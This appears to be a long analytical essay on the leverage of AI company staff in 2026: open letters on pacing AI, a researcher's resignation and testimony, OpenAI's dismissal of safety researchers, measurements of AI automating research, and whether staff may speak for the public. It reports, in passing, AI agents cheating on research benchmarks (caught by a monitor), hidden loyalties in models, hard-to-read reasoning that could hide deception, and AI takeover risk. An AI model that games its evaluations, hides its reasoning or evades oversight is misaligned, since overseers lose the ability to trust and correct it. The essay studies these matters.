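Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape its language. The letter was therefore not a revolt, but it was not simply a company project either, since two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed puts no pressure on him. The companies also had little to lose if the government agreed. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, but it can keep its place if they slow down too. The leading companies might even benefit, since rules on pace could make it harder for others to catch up. The letter was mostly joint lobbying by companies and staff, partly for protection from competition between the companies.

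The employees' support still made the warning harder to dismiss. A politician may suspect a chief executive of exaggerating AI's power to sell it, but more than a thousand employees have less reason to exaggerate. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, commented that such letters give policymakers cover to act. Another reader thought open letters from employees work only when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and expected this one to fail because the US government would not cede control over AI to international bodies.

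The endorsements may also give employees leverage later. If either company lobbied against a serious pacing law, its employees could cite the company's own statement and threaten to leave. The threat would matter because the company would then have something it wanted to protect.

Two other facts complicate the claim that nobody can slow down alone. OpenAI had just paused some training on its own after its agents caused a crisis. The US government was also already controlling model releases company by company. Nolan reported that the government had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another, with few published rules. Tools for pacing AI could make such decisions more consistent and easier to scrutinize. They could also give officials more power over AI companies without giving the public any way to hold those officials to account.

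### Praise and criticism

Mowshowitz called Pacing the Frontier the most important open letter in years and thought its wording was about as strong as it could be without losing important signatories. He praised the organisers for asking only for preparation, so that people who opposed a slowdown now could still sign. He also praised them for writing "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop". He advised employees to keep organising, because they would probably lose their leverage over time.

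Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction, thought the signatories were too gentle. They had opened by saying that AI could greatly improve the future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the commute. The signatories had also suggested using the extra time to develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which he thought would be futile against AI that was rapidly improving itself. He wished they had said that society may need to stop before automated research gets out of control.

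Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought the word "stop" would have driven away many signatories. Their disagreement is largely about the letter's purpose. Vague language was worth accepting if the aim was to show politicians how many insiders are worried, but not if it was to tell the public how worried they are. Soares guessed that the companies' communications teams had fought over the wording, and OpenAI has admitted that it helped draft the letter, which gives that guess some support.

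A rival letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", argued against restricting models that anyone can download. Microsoft organised it and 235 companies signed it. It warned that keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few providers was dangerous, which is also a reason to want a public say over it. OpenAI signed this letter and endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", while Anthropic endorsed only "Pacing the Frontier". The two positions can conflict. If a company releases a powerful model's weights, nobody can stop other people from developing it further, so pacing would have to begin before the release.

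### Coxon's resignation and the government's response

Lawmakers first responded on 4 September, when the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the frontier companies to work together on pacing, according to a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The letter's signatories, however, had asked for government help because the companies were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, had also pointed out that a coordinated slowdown could raise antitrust problems.

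Five days later Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had signed the July letter. His post had more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who led alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for the problem (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Nolan thought such support from people still at the company set this resignation apart from earlier ones (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

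Within days, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon's resignation may have led them to speak sooner, but it did not change their minds. Altman had already told a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace development, and Amodei had signed the July letter. Losing one researcher probably did little to slow Anthropic's work, so the resignation had its effect through publicity, which seems to have pushed executives in a direction they were already willing to go.

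Altman said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, but by mid-September President Trump had rejected a slowdown, mainly because he saw AI as a contest with China. Some of his allies called the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement setting out voluntary steps for the companies. Voluntary steps do not solve the problem the letter's signatories described, because a company that slows down can still lose ground to one that does not.

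Members of Congress expressed alarm but took little action. The News International reported that Coxon's post united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat as saying that Congress should act "with urgency". But Republican senators blocked attempts that same month to fast-track two AI safety bills. The letter therefore won strong support from the companies, which had helped to write it, but very little from the federal government, the only body it asked for anything.

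### Testimony in New York

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, voluntarily and in person. Two other former researchers appeared by video under subpoena: Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares to keep the right to criticise the company, and Alex Turner, who had tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal while at DeepMind.

Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at frontier companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully (Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). The second claim matters more for the power of staff, because an employee can refuse to add a hidden loyalty to a model, or report one, only after noticing it. If Coxon is right, employees had already become a weaker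 check than one would expect from their numbers, even though the companies still needed them.

He described a general danger and careless habits, not a secret plan or a particular crime. His estimate of the chance of catastrophe is a judgement, and other insiders gave different estimates. Turner, for example, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. The claim about unchecked code is easier to test, because an outside auditor could compare how much code AI writes with how much of it people review.

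Turner testified that he had sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures for the Pentagon deal, and that Google had signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing the proposals. That makes it harder to blame the staff's failure at Google on vague demands, because they had a detailed alternative but no way to make the company wait for it.

The companies sent policy staff. When asked to put a number on the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Council Speaker Julie Menin called the answer "flippant at best". SpaceXAI did not appear despite a subpoena, and Menin planned to go to court over it.

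The council was considering ten bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines paid by AI companies that break the law, which could partly make up for the salary and equity they lose. Another would require outside approval for AI systems used in the city. These bills would do little to control what companies train elsewhere, but a public body can use a subpoena to require unwilling former employees to describe what they saw, which a letter-writer cannot do.

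### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Four days before the hearing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research organisation that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in independently. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

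OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information (Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It published no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

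The three replied on 8 October in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They each described a different situation:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only in speech, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way.
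- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to her, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

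They also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information, which reported that a new technique behind OpenAI's Astra model had raised security concerns. The three said it had undermined their own work. Today's models often write out their reasoning in words before they act, so people can check it for signs of deception, but a different design might make that reasoning harder to read. Korbak and colleagues were trying to get the companies to agree on limits to such designs.

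The two accounts are closer than they sound, because an employee can follow a team's habits and still break a written rule, especially a new one. OpenAI has good reasons to control sensitive information, since details of its models could help competitors or attackers, and it cannot let every employee decide alone what outsiders should see. But a company that wanted to discourage contact with critics could use such a rule as a pretext. The text of the rules and a record of what each person shared would help settle the matter, but OpenAI has confidentiality reasons, and perhaps self-interested ones, not to publish them.

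Employees who give METR information without their managers' approval may also have less whistleblower protection than if they went straight to an attorney general, because METR is a private organisation.

### After the dismissals

Korbak and colleagues sent their letter to three bodies that advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI. One was the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. That power does not obviously let it halt the dismissal of safety staff, even though it would depend on them to learn that a release was dangerous.

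The three wanted OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, publish clear rules on working with outside safety groups, and honour Altman's 12 September promise that independent evaluators would get ongoing access like that of employees. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

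That promise could matter a great deal to the public, because an evaluator with an employee's access could see how a model was trained and what it did in tests without depending on OpenAI for salary, shares or a career. But OpenAI would still control that access and, unless a contract or a law guarantees it, could reduce it just when the evaluator finds something embarrassing. Evaluators also learn a lot from talking to staff, who will be more careful about what they say if they believe that OpenAI dismissed Korbak for such conversations.

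OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Wang urged colleagues to take a stand, warning that others would follow if they did not. A week after the dismissals, Forlini described an argument on social media and inside the company rather than a walkout. Wang's former colleagues had reasons to hesitate, because they could not check the accusations and could not easily know how many others would join them.

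Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing letter in July, and they credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". OpenAI helped word the letter and endorsed it. Defending Wang in October would have meant opposing the managers who had supported the letter, and employees had no share sale or offer from Microsoft to make that safer.

The events are consistent with OpenAI welcoming staff who repeat its views and dismissing those who take their concerns elsewhere. They are also consistent with OpenAI's own explanation, because none of the July signatories had to reveal confidential information. Other employees cannot tell which explanation is right, but under either, their safest course is to sign what managers have approved and say as little as possible to outsiders.

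The three ended their letter with a sentence that their colleagues had posted in support of Altman in November 2023: "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

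## December 2026: how far AI has replaced the researchers

How much OpenAI still needs its employees depends on how much of their research AI could continue if they left. No company seems to have tested this directly, for instance by sending a research team away for a month to see what its AI agents achieved. Companies do publish figures on how fast their models improve, how much code AI writes and how often agents finish a task, and outsiders have to guess from these how much of the research AI could continue.

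### What each company has measured

Anthropic has had the closest outside inspection. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On an internal index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

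Readers cannot check that last guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible, but Anthropic had already given the public a more cautious account than its private one. In August it announced that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report it conceded that AI plausibly had. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

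Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress.

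OpenAI, which announced its automated "research intern" in September, was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). This does not mean that agents do three-quarters of the research, because a researcher who can start an experiment by typing a sentence will start many that nobody would have bothered with before. The number of experiments per researcher had also reached a record. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

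The agents' 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks covers only work that researchers delegated to them (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers probably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rate across all their work would be lower.

Google DeepMind reported the least automation. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress. Yet The News International reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either AI's contribution had grown a lot in a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using a looser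 standard.

### Which parts of research still need people

AI has replaced researchers most in writing code and running experiments, and less in choosing what to work on and judging the results, except where a computer can score the choice quickly.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and compared scores. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on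 average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The contest favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents did no better starting from a human idea than choosing their own direction, so they did not seem to need people to choose the method on these problems. People still chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, and set rules against cheating. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. frmsaul (2026) makes the general point in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising.

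AI has also become good at designing experiments once somebody has set the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts the same eight research problems and the same limit on computing time, and a separate AI did all the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The tasks were deliberately easy to score and gave quick feedback.

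Models do much worse when they have to judge a research proposal before anyone has tried it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected experienced safety researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of proposals and estimated that other researchers would agree with them 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which with only 92 pairs is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. But *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded, and researchers can share mistaken preferences.

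Studies of how well AI chooses research directions seem to conflict. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with work that researchers in four fields later published in 2026. The models identified the broad directions the researchers took but rarely their concrete approaches, and expert reviewers marked the proposals down most on their chances of success. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found almost the reverse in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

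Feedback may explain part of the difference between IdeaTaste's and TasteVal's results. TasteVal's models could run an experiment and change the plan if it failed, whereas IdeaTaste's models had to get the plan right without testing it. If so, people are most needed where results take months to arrive or where nobody has agreed how to score them. Choosing the next large training run and deciding whether a model is safe to release are probably both work of that kind.

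### Code, speed and leverage

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much of a researcher's work it can replace. Suppose coding used to take 40% of a researcher's week and AI now writes 90% of the code, so that AI has taken over at most 36% of the work. If specifying and checking that code takes a third of the time saved, the figure falls to 24%. If the researcher left, the agents could keep producing code, but someone else would have to decide what it was for.

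Meanwhile, each remaining researcher may be achieving much more. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Models improve through extra computing power as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress means finding better methods perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes experiments, which need computing power, as well as labour. If labour and experiments matter about equally, effective labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra puts the current increase at about tenfold, as if each researcher worked ten times as fast.

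Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. It is consistent with the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that a staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of judging one's own speed-up. If Cotra is roughly right, the company could lose about ten months of work at the old pace when a researcher leaves for a month, unless AI can continue the work without them.

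The earlier bargaining model gives a rough test of whether AI has raised or lowered the researchers' leverage. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast and a month of it is worth 1.9 times as much, its researchers as a group have more leverage than they would without AI as long as the replaceable share is below about 47%. The table applies this test to all three companies, using replaceable shares that are guesses informed by the measurements above.

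| Company | Evidence | Guessed replaceable share | Leverage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress about 1.9 times as fast, mostly because of AI | 30–60% | 76–133% |
| OpenAI | Agents finish 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks | 25–50% | 50–75%, or more if progress has sped up |
| Google DeepMind | People involved in 88% of code changes; no significant speed-up | 10–30% | 70–90% |

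By these guesses, researchers at all three companies keep at least half of their leverage, and those at Anthropic may have gained some. The estimates would be higher if agents could achieve little without human judgement. They would be lower for a small group of protesters, because colleagues with agents could take on their work. AI may weaken a walkout by 5% of researchers well before it weakens one by 90%.

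### Hiring and pay

The companies still act as if they need people. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, even as AI took over much of its coding. OpenAI planned to add thousands of employees in 2026. These figures include sales and support staff, so they do not show how many researchers the companies hired.

Pay is better evidence of how far AI has replaced researchers. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Dividing that by its larger September workforce still gives more than $600,000 per employee for the six months. Even the effort to automate research depends on scarce researchers such as Lilian Weng, whom OpenAI recruited for it in August.

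Spending on agents is still modest beside such salaries. Kahn reports that OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. If those researchers also get the most out of their agents, leverage may be concentrating in a small group that the company could afford to pay off.

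Retention varies by company and by kind of work. DeepMind has lost senior people it presumably wanted to keep. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, although it still needed people to judge whether its models were safe. Employers may keep bidding for people who make models more capable while treating those who slow a release as expendable.

Hiring can't show how long companies will need researchers. If agents make each researcher more productive, a company has reason to keep recruiting until shortly before it can do without researchers altogether.

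### How much time staff have

The shortest estimates come from extrapolating the current trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. If the extrapolation held, staff would have to use their leverage in 2027, with the organisations and contacts they already have.

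OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher would leave staff about fifteen months, though a first version might still need people to check its work. On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in the year had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away, forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that a major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. This forecast gives staff until about the end of 2028, and if DeepMind's unions lose their ballot, they could not try again before then.

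The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Researchers could lose most of their leverage some years before that, but DeepMind's staff would probably have time for a second attempt at a union, and perhaps a third. Erdil also saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Staff who share these estimates could reasonably spend years organising, but they would be accepting that risk of running out of time in little more than two years.

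## The dispute over whether staff may speak for the public

Critics question what entitles AI company staff to act for the public, who did not choose them and cannot instruct or remove them. Having a great deal of leverage would not by itself give staff the right to use it in everyone's name. Staff who think they have only a year or two to act may not want to spend any of that time on this question.

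### "Nobody elected them"

After the Maven protest, Silicon Valley Watcher asked whether technology companies would now have to "clear all business deals with a workers' council", and whether the military could trust engineers not to sabotage or delay projects they thought immoral. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which took over Maven, argued in 2019 that elected representatives and judges should make such decisions, not engineers. Satya Nadella had given Microsoft's staff much the same answer about the HoloLens contract, though he told CNN (2019) that the company would keep talking to them about it.

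Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019) called Nadella's answer a "remarkable abdication" of the company's responsibility to consider how people might use its technology. The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Someone can accept that an elected government decides which weapons its army uses and still think no supplier is obliged to make them.

In 2026 critics aimed the objection mostly at executives. According to Compact, Pete Hegseth said that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should determine how the military conducts itself. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) argued that officials, unlike private contractors, answer to voters. Dario Amodei partly agreed, acknowledging that Anthropic was not an elected body. He wanted Congress to settle the matter but added that "Congress doesn't move fast".

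A critic in Tech Policy Press gave the fullest version of the objection, arguing that Anthropic was deciding policy for almost 350 million Americans when it attached conditions to a defence contract. Those Americans had not chosen Anthropic's leaders and might not share their views. In the critic's view, it made no difference that Anthropic was within its legal rights or that its limits might be sensible. The argument should apply even more strongly to staff, who lack the executives' authority to decide for the company.

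How much weight the objection that staff are unelected deserves depends on who decides if staff do nothing. In the Pentagon dispute, that was an official appointed by an elected president, but voters still had little to do with the terms. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that when a government depends on private AI, policymaking moves from Congress and the civil service into procurement contracts, with no public input. No legislature has decided most of what a model will or won't do for its users, so without staff influence, those decisions are usually left to a few executives who are also unelected.

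An American election also gives no say to the roughly 96% of people who live elsewhere, including the Chinese internet users whose searches Dragonfly would have censored and the Palestinians whose phone calls Unit 8200 stored. The objection that nobody elected the staff is therefore strong when they try to overrule an elected government about its own citizens' affairs, but weak when they try to overrule a chief executive.

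Some critics reject the choice between companies and officials. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, concluded that "we must renovate our democratic structures" rather than look for a more ethical supplier. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argued that two seemingly contradictory AI industry letters pointed toward the same future. That criticism fits "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories did not ask their own employers to do anything.

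### What makes someone a representative

The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin distinguished two formal conditions. Authorisation is the process by which representatives get their position, such as an election. Accountability is the ability of the people they represent to punish them, for instance by voting them out. Pitkin also thought representatives must act in people's interests and respond to their wishes.

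AI staff have no authorisation from the public, though some have it from their colleagues. The two engineers who wrote *We Are Responsible for the Technology We Bring into the World* in San Jose Inside had just been elected leaders of the Alphabet Workers Union, but the union had a little over 200 members at a company with more than 130,000 employees. Staff are also accountable to their employers instead of the public, which is worse than being accountable to no one. OpenAI could dismiss Tomek Korbak and his colleagues, while the public could neither remove them nor keep them in their jobs.

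The political theorist Jane Mansbridge describes a milder kind of accountability, in which representatives explain what they did and why, and answer questions. Staff can do this, as Jacob Coxon did before the New York City Council, but those who signed letters anonymously can't, even if they had good reasons to hide their names.

Michael Saward doubts that representation has to start with an election. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), he argues that it starts when someone claims to stand for a group and offers that claim to an audience. The group can always reply, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Whether the claim is democratic depends on whether the people concerned accept it when they are free to refuse. Saward also warns that speaking for people can silence them, especially when the speaker has better access to the press and to power.

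Nobody seems to have polled the public on whether it accepts AI researchers as its spokespeople, but a few outsiders have accepted them. In *Dear Google Employees*, Rushkoff (2018) told the Dragonfly protesters that they had demanded information "on all of our behalf". The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls such acceptance audience conferral and distinguishes it from authorisation. A sympathetic writer can make staff more influential without the public's agreement.

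In *How unelected representatives are reshaping democracy*, de Wilde, Vik and colleagues report that some people, particularly in marginalised groups, feel represented by unelected activists such as Greta Thunberg. Unlike Thunberg, who did not work for an oil company, AI company staff are employed by the companies they would be checking.

Laura Montanaro's thesis, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, deals with charities and celebrities, such as Oxfam and the musician Bono, that speak for people who never chose them. She argues that such representatives can be democratic, though they are not always. Her argument rests on the principle that people should have some say in decisions that may affect them. Self-appointed representatives earn their standing by finding those people, mobilising them and giving them ways to guide and sanction whoever speaks for them. AI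 staff could meet this condition but so far haven't.

The staff who protested in 2026 identified some of the people at risk, such as Americans whom the government might put under surveillance, but they organised only one another. To meet Montanaro's condition, they would have to let outsiders help write the demands and drop any those outsiders reject. This is difficult because, as Thomas Fossen explains in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019), a constituency that unelected representatives call into being can't constrain them in advance or punish them afterwards. It is easy to claim to speak for "the public" but hard to answer to it, because it has no membership list and holds no meetings.

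Staff have seldom claimed to represent the public. The Maven signatories wrote that they could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), and the Dragonfly signatories wanted "a seat at the table" for employees (Fortune, 2018). Both groups spoke for themselves. But staff who force a decision on everyone else need some justification for it, even if they don't claim to speak for the public.

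### How staff differ from the public

If AI staff held roughly the same views as other people, it would matter less that nobody chose them to speak for the public. The best comparison is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, conducted in 2024 and published in April 2025.

| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
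| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | 56% | 58% |

The experts Pew surveyed were far more optimistic than the public about AI's effects, but almost as likely to want more control over it. These findings weaken the case for staff choosing AI's values on the public's behalf and lend some support to staff who want to give the public a say. When Pew surveyed the public again in June 2025, only 10% were more excited than concerned about AI.

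Pew chose its experts from people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Many were academics, so the survey can't show what employees of OpenAI or Anthropic think. Those employees may be more optimistic than the experts surveyed, since they chose to build the technology, or more frightened, as Coxon was.

The public may trust the military more than AI researchers do. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and found that they most trusted the US military and university researchers to develop AI. A year later, Zhang and other colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and found that they put little trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons. Both surveys are old, but the difference suggests that letters against Pentagon contracts may not reflect most Americans' views.

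AI staff are also unrepresentative of the public. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2022 and found that 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. This makes them more international than Congress, though few come from countries such as Nigeria or Brazil. It also produces disagreements within companies. *Same Stance, Different Dance*, by mayaakim, reports that Yao Shunyu, who had worked on Claude, attributed about 40% of the decision to leave Anthropic to the company's hostile stance towards China. Yao believed that most employees also disliked the company's wording. If that is right, Anthropic's leaders were not speaking for most of their staff on this issue, and had even less claim to speak for the public.

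Women made up 22% of AI professionals worldwide in 2018, according to the World Economic Forum and LinkedIn. Besides being a question of fairness, this imbalance could skew staff opinion, because 63% of the male AI experts Pew surveyed expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. WIRED reported that employees of six large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, gave nearly 20 times as much to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign as to Donald Trump's. Donors are not typical employees, but this gap is far wider than the one in the national vote, of which Biden won 51%.

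Staff differ from the public most in income. Anthropic's personnel spending in the first half of 2026 came to more than $600,000 per employee, or about ten years' pay for the median full-time worker in the United States. Many of Pew's respondents feared losing an ordinary job to AI and not finding another, a fear that few researchers at such a company need to share.

Much of that pay comes in shares, which creates a conflict of interest as well as a difference in outlook. One of Saward's tests is whether would-be representatives seem independent, owing "nothing troubling in terms of money or backing to others". If a researcher holds $10 million of company stock, and a binding public process would lower the company's value by 5% because the public might forbid profitable uses, that process would cost the researcher $500,000. A purely advisory process would cost the researcher nothing and look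 almost as generous. Staff who hold shares therefore have a reason to prefer the advisory process, and may not notice that they do. Wealth can also make people braver, since someone who has already sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to resign.

### Four acts and the authority they need

The authority staff need depends on what they do. The more an act binds other people, the stronger the justification it needs.

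| Act | Effect on people outside the company | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to take part | None directly, and someone else may do the work | One's own conscience |
| Disclosing facts | They can judge for themselves, though attackers may learn something too | A public interest in the facts that outweighs the likely harm |
| Demanding a procedure that includes others | They gain a say, under rules that staff helped to choose | Reasons that people with other values could accept, and rules they can change |
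| Choosing the values oneself | They have to live with the staff's answer | A mandate from the people affected |

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI over its Pentagon contract is a clear case of refusal. She stopped contributing, and OpenAI and the Pentagon carried on. Quitting a job requires no public mandate. The nine Google engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018 are a harder case, because Google had trouble working around them and their refusal came close to a veto. Even so, people who are hard to replace are not obliged to do work they find wrong. But if staff refuse together and offer to return once the company adopts their policy, they are bargaining over what everyone else gets, and they need a public mandate to do that.

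Disclosure leaves the judgement to the audience, so it requires much less authority than choosing for them. When Google signed its own Pentagon deal, Alex Turner posted that the company "affirms it can't veto usage" (Fortune (2026)). Turner also condemned the deal, but readers were free to disagree, and someone who wants the military to decide how to use its own tools could have welcomed the same terms. Disclosure still gives some power to the people who make it, because they may reveal one fact and withhold another that hurts their case.

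"Pacing the Frontier" comes closest to demanding a procedure. Its signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to decide when to do so. They needed little authority to ask for this, because elected officials could refuse, and President Trump did reject a slowdown. If the signatories had threatened to strike until Trump gave in, they would have needed a far better justification for acting on the public's behalf without being elected.

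OpenAI's staff came closest to the fourth act in November 2023, when they chose the person who would decide the values of its models, though not the values themselves, and suggested directors to supervise him. They had a good claim to be heard about who managed their workplace, but no mandate to decide who would control a technology meant for everyone. Of the four cases, this one required the most authority, and it was also the one in which staff got most of what they wanted.

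The February 2026 letter is harder to classify. An engineer at Google would see asking the company not to provide mass surveillance as refusing to take part, while a Pentagon official would see it as a few hundred strangers trying to impose a policy. The ranking supports the engineer's view to some extent, because the limits were narrow and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. It would support that view much less if every supplier agreed to the same limits, as the signatories hoped.

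### The case for staff and the case against

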